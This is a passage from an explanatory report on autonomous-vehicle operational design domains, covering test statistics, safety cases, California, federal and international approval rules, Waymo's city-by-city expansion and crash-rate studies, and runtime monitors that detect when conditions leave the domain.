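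Evidence is thinner for combinations of conditions. If 1% of the heavy-rain miles pass through work zones, the fleet has 1,000 miles of evidence for the two together, and the upper bound on the crash rate in those conditions is one per 333 miles.

The assumption of a constant rate is also generous, because developers change the software frequently and have to argue that miles driven with an old version still count for the new one. A company that calls in its cars before a storm makes its service safer but stops collecting evidence about storms. If its declared domain includes all rain, storms may remain the part with the least evidence for years.

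Developers can test cars in rainy places, spray water on a test track, or simulate rain. For the last two methods, they must argue that the artificial rain is similar enough to real rain. UL includes the effects of inaccurate simulations among the topics for a safety case.

A safety case can also use counts of near misses, which are more common than crashes. A typical measure is the time until two road users would collide. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2021) explains that such measures usually assume road users keep their current speed and direction. That assumption is weakest when people brake or swerve, so the safety case also needs evidence that the near-miss rate predicts crashes.

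A developer can exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain instead of showing that its cars drive well in it. The developer then has to show only that the cars can stop safely when heavy rain begins, and that this happens rarely enough. This is still a substantial claim, but it is much easier to support.

### Choosing tests from a probability distribution

If developers cannot wait for rare conditions to occur, they must choose which ones to test and how often. Wiesbrock (2026) proposes modeling the ODD as a probability distribution and drawing tests from it at random.

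The tester first divides the ODD into classes of situation, such as a wet curve with a red signal. Ideally, the classes are fine enough that the system is equally likely to fail in every situation within a class. The tester then needs a probability for each class. Entering millions of these by hand is impossible, so Wiesbrock has the tester enter only how common each value is on its own and rules for how values depend on each other, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities.

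Drawing tests at random makes it possible to say how many are enough. Suppose the system may fail in at most one situation in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a failure would establish this with 95% confidence. However, a system that fails half as often as allowed would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure, so most good systems of this kind would be rejected. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both errors, accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one:

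n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here *p₀* is the highest permitted failure rate, *p* is the rate the developer expects, and α and β are the accepted probabilities of the two errors. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and are about 1.645 for an error probability of 5%. With *p₀* = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.00005, the formula requires about 315,000 tests. A limit of one failure in a million requires about 32 million. Wiesbrock therefore recommends combining the method with simulation.

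Random sampling has the same weakness as mileage. If heavy rain makes up 0.1% of the distribution, only about 315 of the 315,000 tests will include it. Even if the system passes all 315, its failure rate in heavy rain could be nearly 1%. Wiesbrock discusses a similar problem with a detector that misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin but still meets the average requirement. The solution is to hold the condition fixed and run a full set of randomly drawn tests under it. This also works for heavy rain, but each condition that gets its own guarantee needs its own 315,000 tests.

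Developers can reuse old tests chosen for other reasons if they weight the results by how common each class is in the operational design domain. The weighting changes the statistical confidence in the results, and it can't help with a class that nobody tested.

Wiesbrock shows how to build such a model for automatic trains, including the weather, the track, signals, road crossings and people or vehicles near the line. A railway is simpler to model than a city street because the narrow space around the track matters most. There is less evidence that the approach improves testing. Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments, based on a simple example, in which even rough probability models worked better than choosing combinations systematically. The full test process is still a proposal, and Wiesbrock concedes that it is hardly possible to define the ideal classes systematically.

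The classes of situations may be a deeper problem than the probabilities. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that developers who rely too heavily on the written ODD gain false confidence, because its categories do not match the network's inputs. Conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, may not be the ones that are difficult for the network. The paper includes a picture of street art that an object detector labelled as a bus, an error that no list of weather and road types would predict. Ryan and McDermid think developers should probe the network to find out which conditions it handles, but admit that they do not know how feasible this is. If they are right, situations in the same written class may have very different failure rates, and a precise sample size will give a misleading impression of certainty.

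### Whether a developer can justify any boundary

The developer writes the safety case, chooses the ODD, and decides what counts as acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen note that UL leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever creates the case. A company that wants to operate in heavy rain could therefore choose a target that its 100,000 miles of evidence already meet. To keep its record clean, a company could also exclude whatever its cars do badly from the ODD, then attribute any crash to conditions outside it.

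UL's rule on exclusions makes the second strategy harder, because the developer must still show that leaving the condition out is safe. The rule doesn't stop a company from declaring too broad a domain, so UL relies on independent assessment and field indicators to address that problem.

The assessment is only partly independent. The standard requires an assessor from outside the development team, but that person may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The company does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside. An assessor can catch a missing prompt or a claim without evidence, but has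 little basis for rejecting a risk target as too lax, because the standard sets none.

Field indicators are a better answer because a company has to commit to a threshold before it sees the results. If it claims that its cars rarely fail to detect pedestrians in the rain, and the number of failures exceeds the threshold, it must either change something or explain why it was wrong. But the company picks both the indicators and the thresholds. Ratiu and colleagues add that a claim can be false even though its indicator stays within limits, that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and that a warning may come too late to prevent a crash. They propose additional indicators to check the first set. One would flag any serious loss that the first set gave no warning of, which would reveal that the set was poor, but only after the loss.

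Neither reply defeats the objection if the company keeps the safety case and the results to itself. Both become much stronger if an outsider can compare the thresholds with the data. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written with a future British regulator in mind, recommends that regulators monitor both leading and lagging indicators instead of a single crash statistic. Someone other than the developer could also set the standard of acceptable risk. Koopman and Widen propose several criteria, all of which a vehicle would have to meet, including lower risk than human drivers in comparable conditions, no negligent driving, and no shifting of risk onto vulnerable people. UL leaves such decisions to others, and regulators have begun to make some of them, for instance in California's safety-case rule.

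## How regulators turn a declared domain into a legal limit

A company cannot deploy automated vehicles in California until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved an application that specifies the ODD. Approval gives these limits legal force, because the company can no longer widen them on its own. Other jurisdictions approve the vehicle instead, or act only after something has gone wrong.

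### Two approvals for a paid ride

The DMV decides whether and where automated vehicles may drive in California, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately licenses companies that charge for rides. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) explains this split and approves Waymo's latest expansion. CPUC staff reviewed Waymo's passenger safety plan, including how riders identify the right car and how they reach the company during a trip. The DMV is responsible for assessing whether the car can drive safely on those roads.

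The two approvals can come months apart. The DMV approved Waymo's larger area on 21 November 2025, but CPUC staff did not approve the updated plan until 14 August 2026. For nearly nine months, Waymo's legal ODD was larger than the area where it could sell driverless rides.

Cities have little say in either decision. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and that local governments should decide whether the service may operate on their streets. Huneycutt ruled these arguments out of scope because safe driving is the DMV's responsibility and local control is a matter for the CPUC's general rulemaking. The company must still notify local authorities of its ODD, the roads it will use, and its days and hours of operation.

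### What a company must certify

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to identify its vehicles' ODD and certify that they are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" it. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted its most significant changes to these rules since 2018.

No driverless car could comply with a literal reading of this limit if snow started mid-trip, because the car has to keep driving itself until it has stopped. Other parts of the rules allow for this by requiring the company to list the conditions in which its vehicles cannot drive reliably, explain how it identifies weather bad enough to require a stop, and describe how the system reacts outside the ODD.

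The company needs a new approval to add areas, road types or vehicle models, to change the automation level or the operating hours, or to remove a listed restriction. It also needs one to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, so a company approved for 35 mph could apparently go up to 50 mph without a new application.

For heavy trucks, the DMV sets some of the limits itself. It bans them from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between depots, fuel stations or other non-residential sites. The DMV had also planned to make companies submit every specific route, but dropped this as too burdensome, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

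### Test miles and the safety case

Companies must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply for driverless deployment. The minimum mileage depends on the vehicle's weight, and vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more count as heavy.

| Stage | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles | Heavy-vehicle miles that may come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 50,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
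| Testing without a driver | 50,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Widening a deployment permit | 25,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 |

Only heavy vehicles can receive credit for miles driven elsewhere. The company must have driven those miles in an ODD comparable to the Californian one and must supply equivalent safety data (Cannon, 2026, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). The DMV does not define "comparable". A Texas interstate may be a fair substitute for a freeway in California's flat Central Valley, but it is a poor one for a mountain pass in winter.

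These totals are statistically small. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a serious crash would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. If heavy rain made up 0.1% of the driving, the company would have driven 50 miles in it. The deployment rules require truck companies to test throughout the ODD and "in all conditions" where they intend the system to operate. For light vehicles, the mileage rule requires only that companies test throughout the ODD.

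Most of the evidence must therefore come from the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 elements of a safety case, including the ODD, remote operations, and testing for known and unknown unsafe scenarios. The DMV reviews a comprehensive description of the case and can consult outside experts. It does not require companies to submit all the supporting evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous", or prescribe a particular standard.

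This is still more outside scrutiny than UL 4600 provides, since UL lets a company keep its safety case private. The DMV also requires that the vehicles not pose an "unreasonable risk", but the law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define this term, so the DMV has considerable discretion. The DMV also relies largely on the company's own testing.

### Restricting a permit instead of suspending it

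Before April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act on smaller problems. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the example of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could not order Cruise to shrink its fleet, so it arranged for the company to halve it voluntarily. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV took away the company's driverless permits after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash.

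California's DMV can now order a company to run fewer vehicles, shorten its hours, put a person in the car, or stop using part of its ODD. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions limits on speed and weather. The DMV lifts a restriction once the company shows it has fixed the problem. It normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit, but it can act immediately against an imminent hazard. It did so on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

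Such an order makes part of the scope of operation legally binding. Waymo can adjust its own operating parameters, so it could have stopped using freeways voluntarily and resumed whenever it liked. Under the order, it needs the DMV's agreement to resume.

The rules for driverless testing explicitly allow the DMV to suspend a permit if a vehicle operates outside its ODD. The deployment rules have no such provision, but the DMV can demand information after an exit and can act if the company gave misleading information or its vehicles pose an unreasonable risk. It is reasonable not to treat every exit as a violation, since a car that stops safely when it meets sudden fog has done what it should.

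A broad ODD is also hard to breach. If a Waymo car drove into floodwater, which its ODD does not exclude, the DMV would have to argue that the car's behaviour was dangerous. The freeway order had a similar basis, since the DMV cited a hazard on roads inside the ODD.

### The federal defect power

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, does not approve ODDs in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which do not prescribe an ODD. NHTSA encourages companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but, as Covington notes, does not approve or comment on them.

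NHTSA's main power applies once vehicles are on the road. Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety defect, which can include performance that creates an unreasonable risk of crashes. This test does not depend on the ODD the company declared, so a tendency to drive into floodwater can be a defect whether or not the ODD excludes floods. The remedy may be better software or a tighter limit on where the car goes.

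The recall power also covers failures unrelated to the ODD. In October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly reports that small rounding errors had led the software to detect a false location mismatch and shut down the driving system. The recall covered three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the company's software fix.

A federal recall can also affect a state permit. A company that files a defect report with NHTSA must send the DMV a copy the same day. The DMV may then immediately suspend vehicles with an open recall related to their driving system. Since a fleet often shares the same software, the suspension could cover every car the company has in California.

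The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority, Cannon reports.

### Approval in Europe, the UK and China

The European Union requires approval before a vehicle enters service. Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, covers fully automated vehicles used within a predefined area, on a predefined route between hubs, or for automated parking. The manufacturer must describe the ODD and show that the system detects the ODD's limits and responds safely when it reaches them. A national approval authority examines the documents, audits the manufacturer's safety management, and has the vehicle tested. Member states keep control over local transport services, so approval does not entitle a company to run a taxi service in a particular city. The original regulation also limited approval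 to vehicles produced in small series.

The United Nations has drafted a regulation for automated driving systems that is broader than its earlier Regulation 157, which covers only automated lane keeping. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, tests, and monitoring in service, all in relation to the ODD the manufacturer defines. A UN working party endorsed it in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. New UN regulations normally take effect about six months after countries receive notice of their adoption, so this one would not apply before early 2027 even if the vote passes in June.

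The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the phrase "locations and circumstances" instead of ODD. The government can authorise a vehicle only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in its intended locations and circumstances, which the authorisation specifies. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle does not meet the requirements, the government can order changes, fine the company, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

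China admits Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles through a pilot programme announced in November 2023. A manufacturer applies together with the organisation that will use the vehicles, and must define the system's operating conditions and prevent it from activating outside them. National ministries approve the vehicle, while the host city opens particular roads to it. The first two approvals came in December 2025. One allowed a Changan car to drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion on named roads in Chongqing, and the other allowed an Arcfox car to do so at up to 80 km/h on named expressways in Beijing.

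### Who writes the boundary and who enforces it

| | Who writes the boundary | Who checks it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company, with some road limits for trucks set by the DMV | The DMV, using test data and a description of the safety case | A demand for information, a restriction, suspension or revocation |
| US federal | The company | Nobody in advance | A recall, if the behaviour is a safety defect |
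| EU | The manufacturer, while member states control local services | A national approval authority, with an audit and tests | Corrective measures or loss of approval |
| UN draft | The manufacturer | A national approval authority, with an audit and tests | Action by the country that granted the approval |
| UK | The company proposes it and the authorisation fixes it | The government | Orders, fines, or a changed, suspended or withdrawn authorisation |
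| China (pilot) | The manufacturer, while cities choose the roads | National ministries and the host city | Suspension or removal from the pilot |

In all of these systems, the company writes at least the first version of the boundary because it knows most about what it has built. The systems differ mainly in how much the regulator adds. The Chinese approvals set a speed limit and list the permitted roads, so a police officer could tell whether a car was breaking them. Waymo's Californian ODD defines the permitted area just as clearly, but it is less clear about snow and ice.

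Narrow approvals like the Chinese ones are easier to enforce, but they require a new decision for each road or speed, which slows expansion even where a system would perform well. Broad approvals avoid that delay but leave the regulator more dependent on incident reports and on the company's own judgement about when to keep its cars off the road.

Advance approval, like the taxonomies it relies on, misses conditions that nobody thought to list, and a car that drives into one may still be within its legal limits. A defect investigation starts from what the car did, so it can cover these conditions, but usually only after a car has encountered one.

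## How a service adds cities and road types

After a company gets approval to drive in a new city, it still has to find out for itself whether its cars will drive well there, and it normally opens only a small part of the permitted area at first. The California DMV, for example, added San Diego to Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but members of the public did not take their first driverless rides there until September 2026.

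### From the first survey to public rides

An expansion begins with people driving through the new area. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) quotes the procedure Uber used when it still had a self-driving unit. Uber's staff drove manually and recorded the area with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They tagged the footage with the road layout and road users, then used the tags to list the scenarios a car would meet and what it should do in each. Waymo and Uber also mapped their areas in full, and their simulators mainly covered the mapped regions.

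Next, the automated system drives with a trained specialist at the wheel, ready to take over. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares the system's performance in the new city with a "proven baseline" and looks for anything unusual about driving there. Before opening in San Francisco, Waymo (2022) checked its sensors in the city's fog, in strong gusts, and in sand blowing off Ocean Beach. Engineers then refine the software where necessary. Waymo says such local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", which would make each expansion easier than the last, but the company gives no figures.

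Many dangerous situations are too rare for engineers to rely on encountering them on the road, so they simulate them. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo picks a set of concrete scenarios for a given ODD and runs the software it intends to release through each one. The simulator records whether the car collides and how likely a serious injury would be. Waymo adds up the results and compares them with acceptance criteria it set in advance. A poor result in one kind of scenario can lead the company to start with fewer cars or a smaller area.

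Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria, in addition to simulation, to decide whether to remove the specialist. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes these criteria, which the company applies to new areas, new vehicles and safety-relevant software updates. They cover, among other things, performance suited to the location, the reduction of known risks, and monitoring that can catch new ones. Two internal bodies, a steering committee and a safety board, check that the remaining risk in the new area stays within targets Waymo set beforehand. Waymo has published the criteria but not the results for San Diego.

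The cars then drive empty or with employees. When California gave Waymo its first driverless testing permit in 2018, the company reserved the first rides for its staff and began in a limited part of the permitted territory. On 8 July 2026, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that Waymo would remove the specialists in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Public rides in San Diego began less than eight weeks later, on 1 September. Waymo gradually admitted riders from a sign-up list, as Compton (2026) describes in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The company opened the service to everyone on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

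A gradual opening limits the harm from a flaw that testing missed, because fewer cars are on the road when the flaw first appears. But it also means the company collects evidence slowly when it knows least about the city.

### Waymo's growth since Phoenix

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. Sources date the Los Angeles opening to either 2023 or 2024, probably because some count early, limited rides. Waymo (2022) said that driving in San Francisco and Phoenix's eastern suburbs had helped prepare its cars for the denser streets of downtown Phoenix.

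Huneycutt gives the dates on which each enlargement in California received its two approvals:

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
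| Further parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) instead dates the CPUC's San José approval to 1 May 2025. Either date puts the two approvals less than ten weeks apart, a much shorter gap than for the latest area.

Waymo expanded onto freeways separately. Its ODD already included them in March 2025, about eight months before the company announced public freeway rides in the Bay Area on 12 November, according to CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway (+ Important Note On Waymo’s Approach)* (2025). A year later, Waymo had allowed freeway driving only in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It has since suspended freeway service in all of them, after the California DMV's order of November 2026.

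### Counting cities and square miles

Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports five freeway areas and, citing the company, a total of 13 "operating areas". Two weeks earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reported 15 cities.

The count of 15 is easy to reconstruct. In November 2025 Waymo served five cities (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) and announced driverless operation in five more (Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando). Nashville, which opened in April 2026, makes 11, the number Jacobs gave in the summer in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Denver, San Diego and Tampa bring the total to 14, which matches Waymo's own count in September, and Las Vegas makes 15. The count of 13 is harder to explain,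 but Waymo may treat some neighbouring cities as one operating area, or the figure may be old.

The number of cities gives little indication of how much of each city the service covers. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported in November 2025 that Waymo could now drive in the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. Waymo gave no timetable for using this area, and Sacramento is not among the 15 cities. The San Diego service covered about 50 square miles when it opened, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. The Los Angeles service covered 210 square miles before its latest expansion and still excludes the airport.

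In late October 2026, Waymo announced its largest recent expansion. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) lists additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. The Californian additions, such as La Jolla in San Diego and Torrance near Los Angeles, appear to lie within the area permitted a year before. If so, they needed no new DMV approval.

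### Why a new city can change the crash rate

A fleet's overall crash rate depends on how it drives in each condition and on how often it meets that condition. If *e(c)* is the share of miles driven in condition *c*, and *r(c)* is the number of crashes per million miles in that condition, the overall rate is

R = Σ *e(c)* · *r(c)*.

This has the same form as the accuracy formula for the cats and dogs, with miles in place of images. Suppose an imaginary fleet expands from a quiet city to a busier one with the same software:

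| Condition | Crashes per million miles | Share of miles, old city | Share of miles, new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| Busy streets by day | 1 | 15% | 40% |
| Busy streets at night | 5 | 5% | 20% |

In the old city the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.8 crashes per million miles. In the new city it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.6. The rate doubles even though the cars drive as well as before in every condition.

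Comparing the fleet with local human drivers partly solves the problem, because humans also crash more often on busy streets at night. Suppose human drivers have 2, 4 and 8 crashes per million miles in the three conditions. If they drove the fleet's mix of miles, they would have 2.6 crashes per million miles in the old city and 4.0 in the new one. The fleet's rate would be 69% below the human rate in the old city and 60% below it in the new one. Even with perfect data, a company that advertised the 69% as a property of its software would overstate its advantage in the new city.

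Human crash rates vary widely between cities and road types. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets (all roads except freeways) 8.4 times as often per mile as those in Boston. Across the 50 largest urban areas in the US, the fatal crash rate on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways. A fleet that starts driving on freeways may therefore lower its overall fatal crash rate without driving any better, so it needs a separate human benchmark for those miles.

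The number of crashes is an even worse guide than the crash rate, because it grows with the fleet. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, while the company's reported crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023.

### What the crash studies measure

The largest published comparison comes from Waymo's safety data page, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas. It weights the human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes. The table gives the rate per million miles of crashes in which anyone reported an injury. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published rates and mileages using the exact Poisson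 method, which Waymo also uses.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |
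| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

For injury crashes, even the upper ends of the intervals are far below the benchmarks in every city. The evidence on serious injuries is much weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta because it had no serious-injury crashes there. By the 3/n rule, though, 8.6 million miles without one shows only that the rate is below about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would average about two serious-injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

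Waymo's page does not adjust for the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, makes that adjustment for 127 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers used traffic data to estimate human crash rates by hour. The rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.7 to 6.2 times the average on weekends. Waymo's cars drive disproportionately at night and in dense districts, and human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Compared with this adjusted benchmark, the fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%), and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

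An independent study is less favourable for individual cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including those without injuries. Waymo had 64, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 1.0 to 1.6. The overall reduction was 68%, but it was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

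The Austin result means very little because, as Collision Repair Mag notes, it rests on only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had roughly two crashes over that distance at the average rate, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result completely. San Francisco is more interesting because Waymo's page shows its best result there. Much of the gap between the IIHS and Waymo figures may come from which crashes they count and which benchmarks they use. IIHS includes crashes without injuries, and its figure for injury crashes across all four cities is an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's. The studies also cover different years and software.

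Neither IIHS nor Waymo has compared crash rates on freeways, the road type Waymo added most recently. IIHS excluded freeways because Waymo did not operate driverless vehicles on them during the study period, and Waymo's page covers only surface streets.

### What the studies show about a city not yet served

Waymo argues that good results in existing cities build confidence in its readiness process, and therefore in its service in the next city. Data from the five cities give this some support. The human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4 across them, while Waymo's injury crash rate varies by a factor of only about 1.7, as one would expect if the software copes similarly well with different streets.

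But Waymo chose these cities, so they are not a random sample, and none gets much snow. If Waymo knew *r(c)* for every condition, it could use the formula with a new city's shares *e(c)* to calculate the overall rate there before carrying any passengers. But *r(c)* is unknown for any condition that the old cities lack.

A rare condition can greatly increase a fleet's overall crash rate. If a fleet with Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles entered a city where 2% of miles involved a condition new to it, a rate of about 34 per million miles in that condition would double its overall rate. However, the fleet would drive only 20,000 of its first million miles in that condition, and would have about a 50% chance of having no injury crash there.

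The local crash record also cannot establish before launch whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate is below the human benchmark for Los Angeles, a fleet would need to drive 1.2 million miles without an injury crash. A fleet with Waymo's average injury crash rate would have a 45% chance of doing so. A company that wants to open within weeks of removing its specialists therefore has to rely mostly on simulation, near misses and its experience elsewhere.

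Insurers have a similar problem when they price cover for a fleet in a new city, a problem that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses. The usual actuarial method is a weighted average:

estimated rate = Z · (local rate) + (1 − Z) · (rate from other cities).

The weight Z starts at zero and rises towards one as local miles accumulate. It should rise faster if cities differ a lot, because results from other cities are then less informative. Estimating how much cities differ takes data from many of them, but Waymo's page has rates for only five. The method also doesn't identify where in a new city the cars will perform badly, which a company needs to know to set its scope of operation.

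### Whether a map-light system needs city limits

Surveying every city is slow, and a detailed map becomes outdated when a road changes. Unlike Waymo, Tesla does without such maps and relies on cameras and a neural network. Supporters argue that such a system could drive wherever a person can, so it would not need limits that follow city boundaries.

City boundaries are a crude way to limit a learned system. A suburb of Phoenix may resemble a suburb of Las Vegas more than it resembles downtown Phoenix. If a company could show that its cars drive well on a certain kind of street in certain weather, it could reasonably ask to use such streets everywhere. A car that needs no map also avoids the risk of following a mapped lane that no longer exists.

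However, mapping is only one reason to expand city by city. The formula for the overall rate applies to any car, with or without a map. Fog, local driving habits and the share of night driving still differ between cities, and the images a camera-based system learns from may not represent the new city. A map can also help with conditions that are hard to see, such as an underpass that tends to flood. Driving without one may therefore reduce the cost of entering a city, but the company may need more evidence about the cars' perception.

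Waymo's competitors have also started in particular cities. Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin, and NHTSA opened an investigation a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Police1 reported that Amazon's Zoox opened a limited service in Las Vegas in September 2025. In China's national pilot programme, the host city decides which roads to open, so an operator such as Baidu would still have to expand road by road even if its cars needed no map.

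Crash data could show whether a map-light system performs equally well in cities where it has not driven before, but outsiders would need to know the miles driven in each city as well as the number of crashes. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections, across all the companies that report to NHTSA. This can show which situations are relatively troublesome for a fleet, but not how often the fleet crashes per mile, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every situation would have the same mix.

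## How a vehicle detects that conditions have left its domain

A geofence keeps a car inside the area where its company has decided to operate, but the weather, the road surface and the traffic can change during a trip. The car has to detect when these changes put it outside its ODD. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how researchers have gradually turned the ODD from a static description into an input for software that monitors conditions during the drive.

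Two kinds of monitor can detect that conditions have left a vehicle's domain. An *attribute monitor* compares current conditions with the domain's written limits, for example by checking whether rainfall exceeds 7.6 mm per hour. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor* instead checks whether the sensor data, or a neural network's internal response to them, look unlike the development data.

### Checking the written limits

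An attribute monitor needs a current value for every entry in the ODD. For the imaginary port-city taxis, satellite positioning and a map provide the zone, road type and speed limit, and the car measures its own speed. Rainfall is harder to measure because a windscreen sensor detects drops on the glass, not the rate of rainfall in millimetres per hour. To detect standing water, work zones or a horse, the car has to interpret camera images or laser returns, usually with a neural network.

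The comparison takes only a few simple rules. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that engineers can verify and certify such rules. But a correct rule doesn't help if its input is wrong. If the network labels a flooded underpass as wet asphalt, the rule against standing water will not trigger. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the result: the system keeps driving outside its ODD without detecting the exit. If a fault then occurs, the car's ability to reach a minimal risk condition may depend on luck.

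Fixed limits also cause trouble when conditions hover around them. If an ODD requires humidity below 90% and the humidity is about 90%, the car may enter and leave its ODD many times in a few minutes. One remedy, called hysteresis, is to set separate limits for leaving and returning. The taxi could declare an exit at 7.6 mm of rain per hour and declare a return only once the rain drops below 6 mm per hour.

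### Recognising conditions with a general-purpose model

Training a separate network for every condition in a long ODD would take a lot of work. Ünal and colleagues therefore tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise the conditions without special training. They collected ten photographs for each of their 232 concepts and asked the models what each photograph showed.

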